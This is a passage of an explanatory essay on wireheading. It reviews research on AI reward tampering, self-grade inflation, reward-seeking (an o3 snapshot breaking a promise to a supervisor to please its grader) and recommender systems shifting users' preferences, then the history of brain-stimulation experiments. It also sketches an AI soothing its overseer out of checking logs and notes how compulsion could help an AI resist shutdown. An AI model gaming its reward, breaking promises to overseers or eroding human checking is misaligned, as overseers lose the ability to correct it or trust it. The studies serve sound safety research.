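Researchers have tested parts of this theory by building reward channels that a system can easily interfere with. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that the models could game, starting with flattery. In rare cases, the models went on to tamper with their own reward without being trained to do so, which suggested that milder kinds of gaming could lead to tampering.

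*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ting, examines what happens when a model grades its own work. The experiments used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds under each of three conditions. In the control condition, reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model received the grade it gave itself as its reward.

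Africa and Ting first proved that, under certain assumptions, the model's best strategy is to always award itself the maximum reward. That maximum is 1, while honest work earns at most some amount *r* below 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. A model that always awards itself the maximum collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). A model that works honestly for one step and does as well as possible afterwards collects at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is 1 − *r*, which is always positive. The proof is short because it assumes that the model can give itself the full reward whenever it wants, forever, with no chance of anyone noticing.

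The results mostly matched the prediction. On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its work was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 on average on summaries and by about 0.20 on film reviews. Cheating did not always replace work, since Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the answers right.

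The figure of 0.92 overstates the effect of the reward. In the honest condition, where inflating grades did not increase the reward, self-grades on summaries were still about 0.55 too high, so making the grade the reward added only about 0.37. Even the 0.55 may be partly an artefact, because the outside measure compared each summary's wording with that of a reference text, and a good summary in different words scores badly. The difference between the two conditions is more reliable than either number alone, and it shows that models inflate their grades more when the grade is the reward.

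*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested the idea that limiting how much reward an agent can get might remove the temptation. It used simple agents that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Besides a reward for reaching the goal, the agents had three artificial "needs": to see new views, to pick up an object and to open a door. The needs grew with time, and events in the grid relieved them. Each need began at 0.5, so the sum of their squares, called the *drive*, began at 0.75. An agent gained reward whenever the drive fell and lost reward whenever it rose. Over a whole episode, the total reward from these changes equalled the starting drive minus the final drive, so no agent could gain more than 0.75 from relieving its needs.

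Metoyer then turned an otherwise useless action into a button that reset all three needs to zero. The button reduced the number of training runs that solved the task from 71 out of 80 to 2 out of 80. In a second task, it reduced the number from 20 out of 20 to none.

The trained agents would have received more reward by solving the task. On 200 sample layouts, Metoyer found routes that pressed the button once or twice, still reached the goal, and earned a reward of at least 1.46. The agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts. Metoyer did this check after the experiments, so it was not a preregistered prediction, but it rules out the simple explanation that the agents had found a way to get more reward than they would by solving the task.

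In the setting Metoyer used for this comparison, agents solved the task in 1 of 20 runs when pressing the button carried no penalty, 3 of 20 when each press carried a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 when the penalty was 0.1. Agents with no needs, only the reward for reaching the goal, succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. An artificial need that agents could satisfy without penalty was therefore worse than no need, although the same need helped them learn when there was no button.

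The agents' behaviour was close to random, so it does not show that they chose comfort over work. An agent acting entirely at random would have pressed the button on about 14 per cent of steps, and in two of the four main settings the trained agents pressed it less often. Metoyer prefers to say that the agents failed to learn the task, rather than that they learned to tamper. One untested explanation is that even random presses keep the needs close to zero, so the agent's reward hardly depends on anything else it does, and it fails to learn from the occasional reward for reaching the goal. The experiments covered one learning algorithm and two tasks, and Metoyer makes no claim about people or animals.

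The result still matters for the theory, because arguments about instrumental goals describe what a perfect maximizer would do, and a perfect maximizer in Metoyer's grid would have reached the goal. Real learners can abandon a task even when doing so earns them no extra reward, so removing an incentive to tamper does not guarantee that a system will do its job.

None of these experiments involved changing a person to get more reward. The models and agents could easily raise their reward by typing a grade, pressing a button or editing some code. A person reacts slowly and unpredictably, and may notice what is happening and complain. The experiments support the general claim that training can favour control of a reward over the work it is supposed to measure, but they do not measure how readily a system would learn to gain that control through a person.

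### Whether trained systems seek reward

The argument about the card and the camera assumes that the system tries to get reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training does not have to produce such a system. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever behaviour led to it. A child whom teachers praise for neat handwriting may grow up to write neatly without caring about praise, and would then have no interest in a machine that gave praise at the press of a button. Similarly, an AI system might reliably do things that earned reward in training without having any concept of reward, let alone a plan to get more of it by influencing the people who judge it.

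Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, makes a related distinction between reward hacking and *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on the answer. An AI system playing a boat-racing game hacked its reward by driving in circles, which scored highly but was not what the designers intended. It was not seeking reward, because it had no concept of reward. A coding model could seek reward without hacking it. It might see a way to cheat on its tests, work out that a grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem properly. It would then behave as its designers wanted, but only as long as it expected the grader to notice cheating.

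Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader and the developers want the same thing, because a model that follows the grader then behaves identically to one that follows the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, address this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents state that graders reward a certain way of writing code and that users prefer another, while the other copy's documents say the same with the two styles swapped. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If each tends to write code in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the user, and the size of the difference between the copies shows how strongly.

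Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a model might disbelieve it or recognize the test. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models, which they had trained to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The grader's measured influence also rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward.

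The main tests used snapshots of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needs the tool to finish its task. Results for an early and a late snapshot appear in the longer version of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*:

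| Snapshot | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents always gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late snapshot followed the grader, so it broke its promise far more often when the grader favored finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty than when these preferences were reversed. The documents about honest grading made it keep its promise. Those about finishing the task had little effect, since it had broken the promise about as often before reading any of them. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, though by differing amounts, while the influence of other authorities changed relatively little.

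Turner's observation is consistent with this result. Højmark and colleagues cite it and accept that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all. They add evidence that at least one large model did come to track its grader, and did so more as training continued. This undermines any general assurance that trained systems won't seek reward, though it doesn't show that all of them will. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the same method did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. One negative result on a different model can't overturn the findings on o3, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or on how developers train it.

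Theorists are trying to work out what reward-seeking depends on. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a study of a toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model divides the same amount of practice among 1,000 kinds of task instead of 10. A trick that works on only one kind gets a hundredth as much practice, but working out what the grader wants is useful on every kind, so it gets as much practice as before. In the toy model, sufficiently varied training could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start.

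The graders in the o3 experiments were automated, and the late snapshots tended to follow them even when users wanted something else. A model like that has no special reason to make people content, because it does not track their approval. That could change if much of its reward came from human raters. A model that had learned to work out what any grader rewards might treat a person as one more grader, although it would still have to go from giving people what they like to changing what they like.

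A system could also take that step without seeking reward. The boat went in circles because circling had earned points, though the system steering it had no notion of points. A chatbot could likewise acquire the habit of making users fonder of it or less critical if doing so earned it higher ratings during training. Turner's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a system will scheme to pacify its judges, but a much weaker reason to doubt that training could make pacifying them a habit.

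## When changing a person's preferences earns more reward

If the household assistant changes its owner's standards, the owner can rate the same kitchen differently before and after the change, and somebody has to decide which rating counts. Most training methods don't address this because they treat people's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and work out when a system would earn more reward by changing people's preferences.

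### A judge who can change

A reinforcement learning task usually has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a set of possible *cognitive states* for the person. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The rule now covers both the world and the person, so an action can change θ.

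With a single reward function, at least one policy is the best. With several, there may be no policy that every version of the person would rank first, and designers have to choose whose judgement to use. Two simple choices are:

- **Real-time reward:** judge each moment by the person as they are at that moment, and add up the scores: R_θ₀(first action) + R_θ₁(second action) + …
- **Initial reward:** judge every moment by the person as they were at the start: R_θ₀(first action) + R_θ₀(second action) + …

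Developers can end up with one of these without discussing it. A recommender system that learns from clicks is close to the first, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. A system that learns a person's preferences once and then trains against that fixed record is close to the second.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob scores each act of influence at −100 and each step of being left alone at +10. The converted Bob scores influence at +100 and being left alone at −100. Over ten steps, the totals are:

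| Policy | By Bob's changing judgement | By the original Bob | By the converted Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always influence | −100 + (9 × 100) = 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never influence | 10 × 10 = 100 | 100 | −1,000 |

A system that maximizes real-time reward will convert Bob, because converting him earns 800 instead of 100. It accepts one bad score to get nine good ones. Bob gives the good scores sincerely, since after the conversion he wants what he gets.

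Even if the numbers are right, the total of 800 doesn't show that Bob is better off converted. It treats a point from the original Bob as equal to a point from the converted Bob, and the example gives no reason to do so. If the original Bob had scored the first act of influence at −1,000, constant influence would total −100 and the system would leave him alone. He might therefore exaggerate his objection to protect himself, but the converted Bob could exaggerate his enthusiasm too. Carroll and colleagues point out that this exaggeration has no natural end.

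The same scores can also describe influence that many people would welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while tired, but once she has more energy she is glad of it and wants more. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone can't justify both views with a formula that uses only the scores.

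### The same arithmetic for oversight

Another of the paper's examples comes closer to human wireheading. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learned in training that people are more satisfied when it soothes their worries about their health than when it encourages good habits, so it soothes her. Alice keeps eating badly and is truly satisfied.

Bob's numbers can also illustrate how a person loses interest in checking an AI system, though nobody has measured them. Suppose Ruth's job is to check a system's decisions, and the system's reward is the score she gives it each evening. At first she gives −100 for a day when it talks her out of checking and +10 for a day when it lets her check. Once it has soothed her, she gives +100 for a day of reassurance and −100 for a day when it urges her to look at the logs again.

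Over ten days, constant reassurance earns the system a reward of 800, while letting Ruth work earns it 100. When she took the job, Ruth would have scored the reassurance at −1,000. She still has her password and her authority to stop the system, but she no longer wants to use them.

Real people seldom change their preferences in a day. If Ruth takes *k* days to change, giving −100 on each of them and +100 on each day after, reassuring her for *H* days earns a total of 100(*H* − 2*k*), compared with 10*H* for leaving her alone. Reassurance earns more only if *H* is greater than about 2.2*k*, so if she takes 30 days to change, the system has to plan at least 67 days ahead for reassurance to earn more.

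The result also depends on how generously Ruth scores the system once she is soothed. If she gave only +10 for a day of reassurance, the system would never make up for the bad scores at the start. For the argument to hold, pacified people must score more generously than people who check, and only measurements of real people could show whether they do.

### How far ahead the system plans

A system's *planning horizon* is the number of steps over which it adds up reward. With a horizon of one step, influencing Bob earns −100 and leaving him alone earns 10. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, and with three they are 100 and 30, so influencing him first earns more with a horizon of three steps.

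Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of models, in which the person has two possible cognitive states, actions have deterministic effects, and the change is permanent. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the best average without it, the system earns more by changing the person when its horizon is long enough. Any reward it gives up to make the change is lost only once, while the gain continues at every later step.

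This seems to favour short horizons, because a system that optimises only its next reward can't learn a month-long plan or accept a loss today for a gain next week. But a short horizon can also lead a recommender to ignore the later harm from influencing users. For example, it will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the service later. A recommender with a longer horizon will avoid clickbait, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon could also allow a recommender to discover slower strategies, such as encouraging addictive use.

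A longer horizon does not always favor influence. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the reward from influence shrinks a little at each step, and influence earns more than inaction for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

A short horizon also fails to protect someone who has already changed. A system that looks one step ahead would leave the original Bob alone, but if somebody else had converted him, it would keep influencing him because he immediately gives +100 for being influenced. Likewise, it would keep Ruth pacified if she already was, though it would not start pacifying her.

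### Holding people to their first judgement

If the system judges everything by the original Bob's preferences, it won't convert him, because he scores constant influence at −1,000. But "original" only means "as he was when the system learned his preferences". If the system learned them after his conversion, its best policy is to keep him converted, and if he drifted back to his old outlook by chance, it would convert him again over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every year may not prevent this, because he will give the same answer as long as he stays converted.

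The effect on oversight therefore depends heavily on when developers record what people want. A system earns no reward for soothing people if developers record their preferences while they still insist on checking AI systems. But if developers wait until people have lost interest in checking, the system has an incentive to keep that interest from returning.

Lock-in can also hinder changes that people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user called Charlie, who at the time endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

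The initial-reward objective also does not reliably stop a system from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, and according to his original preferences it should. Once he is a poet, he hates it and would score each further step of that life at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because the objective counts only his original preferences.

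### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, including the two above. The table shows the result of each for Bob, with a ten-step horizon unless otherwise noted.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
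| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back on everything | Converts him, even with a one-step horizon | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he began that way | Locks people in |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
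| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their judgement develops | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he is already | Chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose |
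| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Leaves him alone | May forbid almost everything |

Final reward resembles training on human feedback, because a person comparing two replies judges them only after reading both. If a reply changes the person's opinion in its favor while they read, they judge it by the changed opinion.

ParetoUD is the most cautious proposal. The "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, meaning that every version of the person must rate the system's policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that could not be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Constant influence fails because the original Bob scores it at −1,000, compared with 100 for inaction. Diana's numbers are the same, so the trainer may not nudge her either. This rule would prevent a system from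 pacifying Ruth, but it would also prevent much teaching, therapy and encouragement.

Each of the eight notions therefore fails in at least some cases, either by allowing influence that people would reject or by forbidding nearly everything. This result covers only eight formulas and a few small examples, so it does not prove that a ninth would fail. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a neat solution exists, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without one. They also note that their model has no direct way to record a *meta-preference*, such as a wish by Ruth never to be talked out of checking.

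### Why behaviour can't settle the matter

A system can't work out from behaviour alone whether a person's new preferences are genuine, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Designers therefore can't avoid the choice by leaving that judgement to a system that only observes behaviour.

They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The planner turns *R* into the person's policy, π = *p*(*R*). An observer who knew π would know what the person would do in every situation. Yet any reward function can lead to any policy given the right planner, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it receives.

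The same behaviour can fit different preferences. Someone who eats chocolate every day may love it and be good at getting what they want, may hate it and fail every time to avoid it, or may want nothing at all and act from habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science, doesn't help either, given a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity. Reversing both the wants and the planner produces an account about as short as the original, so simplicity doesn't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. Trivial accounts, such as "this person wants to do whatever they do", are among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that any realistic account of human wants and biases is longer.

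In an appendix, they apply this to a system that overrides people's preferences through propaganda, drugs or coercive brain surgery, and they call the surgery a form of human wireheading. Suppose the person afterwards acts exactly as someone with new preferences would. The person may now have those preferences and be pursuing them rationally, or may have the same preferences as before but be unable to act on them because of what the system did. If Ruth no longer checks the logs, all her behavior fits both explanations.

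A system that is nearly sure which explanation is right could still gain by acting on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores 50 if it leaves a person alone. Changing the person's preferences scores 100 if the new preferences count and 49.9 if only the old ones do. With a 1 per cent chance that the new preferences count, changing them has an expected score of (0.01 × 100) + (0.99 × 49.9), or about 50.4, which is more than 50. Because the system picks the new preferences, it can look for some that are very easy to satisfy and do little harm by the old standard.

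People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting rationally. People don't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone, so designers would have to build something similar into a machine.

Information about what goes on inside a person can also help. A poker player may call a bet to win, or to flatter an opponent by losing to a hand the player thinks is better. The call looks the same either way, but the player's reasoning is different. A transcript of what the system said to Ruth would be another kind of useful evidence, but somebody would still have to decide which ways of changing her mind were acceptable.

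### Simulated recommender systems

Before Carroll and colleagues set out their general model, researchers had tested parts of the idea on simulated recommender systems. These experiments show what a learning algorithm does when influencing users earns it more reward, but not how easily real users change, because the experimenters wrote the rules for how the simulated users changed.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a change in the training method could make a system exploit an opportunity it had previously ignored. In their simulation, a recommender had to predict users' clicks. Users became more interested in any topic it placed at the top of the page, and used the service more or less depending on how much they liked what they saw. The recommender could improve by getting better at predicting the users it had,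 or by ending up with users who were easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a recommender at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but users' interests and the mix of people using the service also shifted faster and further. This extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Among less accurate ones, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training.

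In a smaller test, an agent plays repeated rounds against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent designed to maximise only its immediate reward should never cooperate. Almost none did under ordinary training, but many did under population-based training with large populations. A system designed to ignore the future can therefore still learn to give up reward now for more later, because selection favours whatever behaviour has earned more reward over time.

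In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) objected that leading recommender research used different algorithms from those in that study. They used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train a recommender to make 30 recommendations in a row from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

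The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out a user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles during the second quarter, although they seldom clicked on them. This made the users more partisan, so they clicked more on the left-wing articles that followed. The recommender exploited every simulated user in this way except the centrist. As with Bob, it gave up some reward at first to make the user easier to please later.

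Kasirzadeh and Evans also dispute calling such influence "reward-function tampering", the label the previous section used for the household assistant. In a recommender, the rule "one click, one point" never changes. The user is part of the environment, and the system changes how the user will respond. The modeller decides whether to count the user as part of the reward function or part of the environment, but the choice matters in practice because several proposed remedies for reward-function tampering assume that the user's hidden preferences don't affect what the system observes next, which can't be true of a recommender that learns from clicks.

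*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, measured how much a recommender's score depends on whether it is judged by users' initial preferences or their shifted ones. In one comparison using simulated users, an ordinary recommender scored 7.49 by the shifted preferences but −0.08 by the initial ones. A recommender penalized for shifting preferences scored 5.28 and 6.21, respectively. Someone who looked only at how satisfied the users were at the time would have preferred the ordinary recommender, which had changed them more.

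These results don't show whether recommenders on real platforms discover harmful long-term strategies of this kind, which Carroll and colleagues still described as an open empirical question in 2024. Krueger and colleagues had supported the advice to keep systems short-sighted, but Carroll and colleagues qualified it by pointing to clickbait.

### Assistants that hold people back

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models the danger that an AI system might keep people's values from changing. It simulates a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate *M* of its user's values *V*, and at each step it moves *M* a fraction λ of the way towards *V*. Meanwhile, it pulls *V* towards *M* with strength α. Experience pulls *V* with strength *w* towards *E*, the values that would serve the user best in present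 circumstances. Friends and chance also affect *V*.

Leaving out friends and chance, these rules imply that if circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, the user's values eventually trail behind them by

(*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant's pull, the gap would be *v*/*w*. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, the pull makes the gap five times as wide. The assistant only reflects the user's past values back at them persuasively. It has no aim of its own for the user and isn't trying to earn more reward.

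Tomašev and colleagues also describe *trust traps*. In their model, people use an assistant more when its picture of them matches their own values, whether or not those values still suit the world. A user and an assistant can therefore keep agreeing with each other while the values they agree on suit the world less and less. Assistants that adapt do better in the simulations, but the researchers assumed that some set of values fits each situation best, and they assumed how strongly the assistant influences the user instead of measuring it.

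An assistant of this kind could help or harm human oversight, depending on what its user initially believed. It might preserve a wish to stay in charge that would otherwise have faded, or the easy trust that someone formed when AI systems were weak, long after the systems had become powerful enough to need more checking.

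## Acting directly on the brain

Models in which a system earns reward by changing people don't specify how it would change them. The most literal method, which gave wireheading its name, is to send electric current into the brain's reward areas. Experimenters have done this to animals and people since the 1950s. The current can certainly take over a person's behaviour, but the evidence that it makes anyone content is much weaker.

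### Olds and Milner's rats

James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, was passing weak current into rats' brains when he saw one rat return to the place where it had received the current, as if looking for more. According to *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of American neuroscience, rats in further experiments could switch the current on themselves by using a lever. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats would work with current as their only reward if it went to certain sites, including the septal area, deep in the middle of the forebrain.

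In later tests, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed the lever several thousand times an hour. They crossed electrified grids to reach it, and in a 48-hour session they kept pressing until they were exhausted. Rats with electrodes farther forward slowed sharply after four to eight hours, so even in rats the effect depends on where the electrodes are.

Olds and Milner killed their rats to examine the brains and never measured starvation, though popular accounts often say the rats starved to death. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, say in their introduction that the rats died, but correct the story later. In a separate experiment in the 1960s, rats neglected food to press the lever, but the experimenters recorded only weight loss because they needed the animals alive at the end.

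Olds called the sites "pleasure centers" in 1956, but in his final publication, from 1977, he called it an unanswered question whether they had anything like pleasure in common (quoted in Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015, *Pleasure systems in the brain*).

### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began stimulating patients' brains in 1950, before the rat experiments. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) reports about 100 patients over three decades. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, most came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, and Heath's team left the electrodes in for days at first and later for years.

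Some of this work was abusive. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes a 1963 study from Heath's group on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The researchers gave him a lever and a button, connected them to sites they had classed as rewarding or aversive, and kept changing which control did what. They called him "clearly nonnormal" and never recorded that he had agreed to the experiment or understood its purpose. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* reports that Heath also tested a "brainwashing" drug on a prisoner for the Central Intelligence Agency and denied it for decades.

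The best-known patient is a 24-year-old man whom Heath called B-19. He had epilepsy and suicidal depression, and he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so it is doubtful that he consented freely. The experiment aimed to make him heterosexual. Heath paid a prostitute $50 to have sex with B-19 in the laboratory while the team stimulated his brain. Heath claimed that the conversion lasted, but a later review of his work casts doubt on this.

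Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, report that electrical stimulation of the septal area produced pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation in the patient, known as B-19. The figures that made the case famous come from a second paper Heath published that year, as quoted in Scientific American. Given a button that controlled the current, B-19 stimulated himself 1,200 times in three hours, or once every nine seconds on average. He did so 1,500 times on another occasion and 900 times on a third. He protested whenever the staff took the button away.

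B-19's presses were counted, but the claim that the current felt pleasurable comes from Heath. Berridge and Kringelbach point out that Heath never quoted B-19 as saying so. The current also made B-19 want sex more, whereas a direct supply of pleasure might have taken its place. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and of reading what he wanted into the data.

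Other doctors tried stimulating the septal area to treat severe pain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that one of them controlled pain in only one of six patients. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes a larger series, in which 12 of 19 patients had partial relief. Weak current eased the pain, and stronger current brought a feeling of well-being and relaxation. A third doctor noted flushing and nausea. The relaxation is the closest thing to contentment in these studies, but even an hour without pain would have been a great improvement for these patients, so it is hard to tell what the same current would do for someone who already felt fine.

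### A patient who could not stop

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Surgeons had implanted it to treat chronic pain, and she controlled the strength of the current with a dial. The current also gave her erotic sensations, and she began stimulating herself compulsively.

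At her worst, the patient stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and family, according to the case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase the current. Over two years she developed anxiety attacks, a sense of detachment from herself, bouts of excessive water drinking and "virtually complete inactivity". Portenoy and colleagues also found that the current weakened her left side and impaired her verbal abilities while it was on.

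A person in this condition would not oversee an AI system, or anything else. But she was anxious and ill, and she knew something was wrong. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. The stimulation had not removed her wish to want it less.

Compulsion of this kind could still help an AI system avoid being shut down. If the system supplied the current, someone like B-19 would protest any attempt to switch it off. But that person would care a great deal about who was in control, and might well side with anyone who offered a stronger current. Portenoy and colleagues' patient shows that addiction to brain stimulation is possible, but one case isn't enough to estimate how common it would be. Most electrodes of this kind also have no dial that the patient can turn up without limit.

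### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure that something gives, from *wanting*, the motivation to get it. People mostly want what they like, but the two depend on partly different brain systems, and an experimenter can raise one without the other.

A rat that eats a lot may want food without liking it, so Berridge measures liking by facial reactions. Rats, like newborn babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In 1991, he and Valenstein electrically stimulated the hypothalamus in rats, which made them eat at least four times as much as normal. The rats did not lick their lips more at a sweet taste, as they should have if the stimulation had made food more delicious. If anything, they gaped, as they do at bitter tastes.

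Experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger that many people think of as the brain's pleasure signal, support the same conclusion. Berridge and Kringelbach review studies in which rats lost about 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant pathways and still showed normal liking for sugar. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate the pleasantness of sweet tastes as highly as other people do. Raising dopamine doesn't increase people's ratings of pleasure. Some patients on high doses of drugs that imitate dopamine begin to gamble or shop compulsively, but typically don't report intense pleasure from it.

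Compulsive pressing therefore isn't evidence of happiness. If the current raises wanting, each press makes the person want to press again, whether or not they enjoy it. An observer mistakes this eagerness for pleasure, and Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that the person pressing may do the same, because people have no practice in telling wanting from liking. They also warn that wanting without liking can turn into anxiety or frustration, which fits the case of the woman with the dial. They say that most published cases do not look very pleasant, but they don't rule out that some electrodes have caused pleasure.

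Real liking has a physical basis that someone could manipulate. In rats, Berridge and others have found "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in size, where a tiny injection of an opioid drug at least doubles how much the rats lick their lips at a sweet taste. One lies in the nucleus accumbens, a structure involved in motivation, and fills about a tenth of it. Injecting the same drug a little farther back halves the liking. The hotspots also depend on one another, so stimulating one has no effect on liking if an experimenter blocks opioid activity in another. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the whole circuit as small and fragile compared with the one for wanting.

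This suggests that contentment would be hard to produce with an electrode. The brain systems that are easiest to stimulate make people want things, while those that make people enjoy things are small and surrounded by tissue that can have the opposite effect. The hotspot experiments also amplified an existing pleasure, the taste of sugar. Human wireheading would require satisfaction even when nothing pleasant is happening, and no hotspot experiment has tested for that.

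### What brain implants do to mood and motivation

In modern *deep brain stimulation*, surgeons place thin electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered device under the skin of the chest. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease and tremor. Researchers have also tried it for depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and other psychiatric conditions. These patients provide better evidence than Heath's because doctors follow them for years and have rules about consent, but the most striking effects come from reports on individual patients.

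Brain stimulation can cause elation. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a woman with an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in treating Parkinson's disease. When doctors first switched it on, she acted as if she were in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. She then bought clothes without restraint. As the stimulation continued, she grew tense and hostile and came to believe that her sons were plotting to take her money. A New York Review of Books review of Lone Frank's book on Heath mentions thrifty patients who became pathological gamblers.

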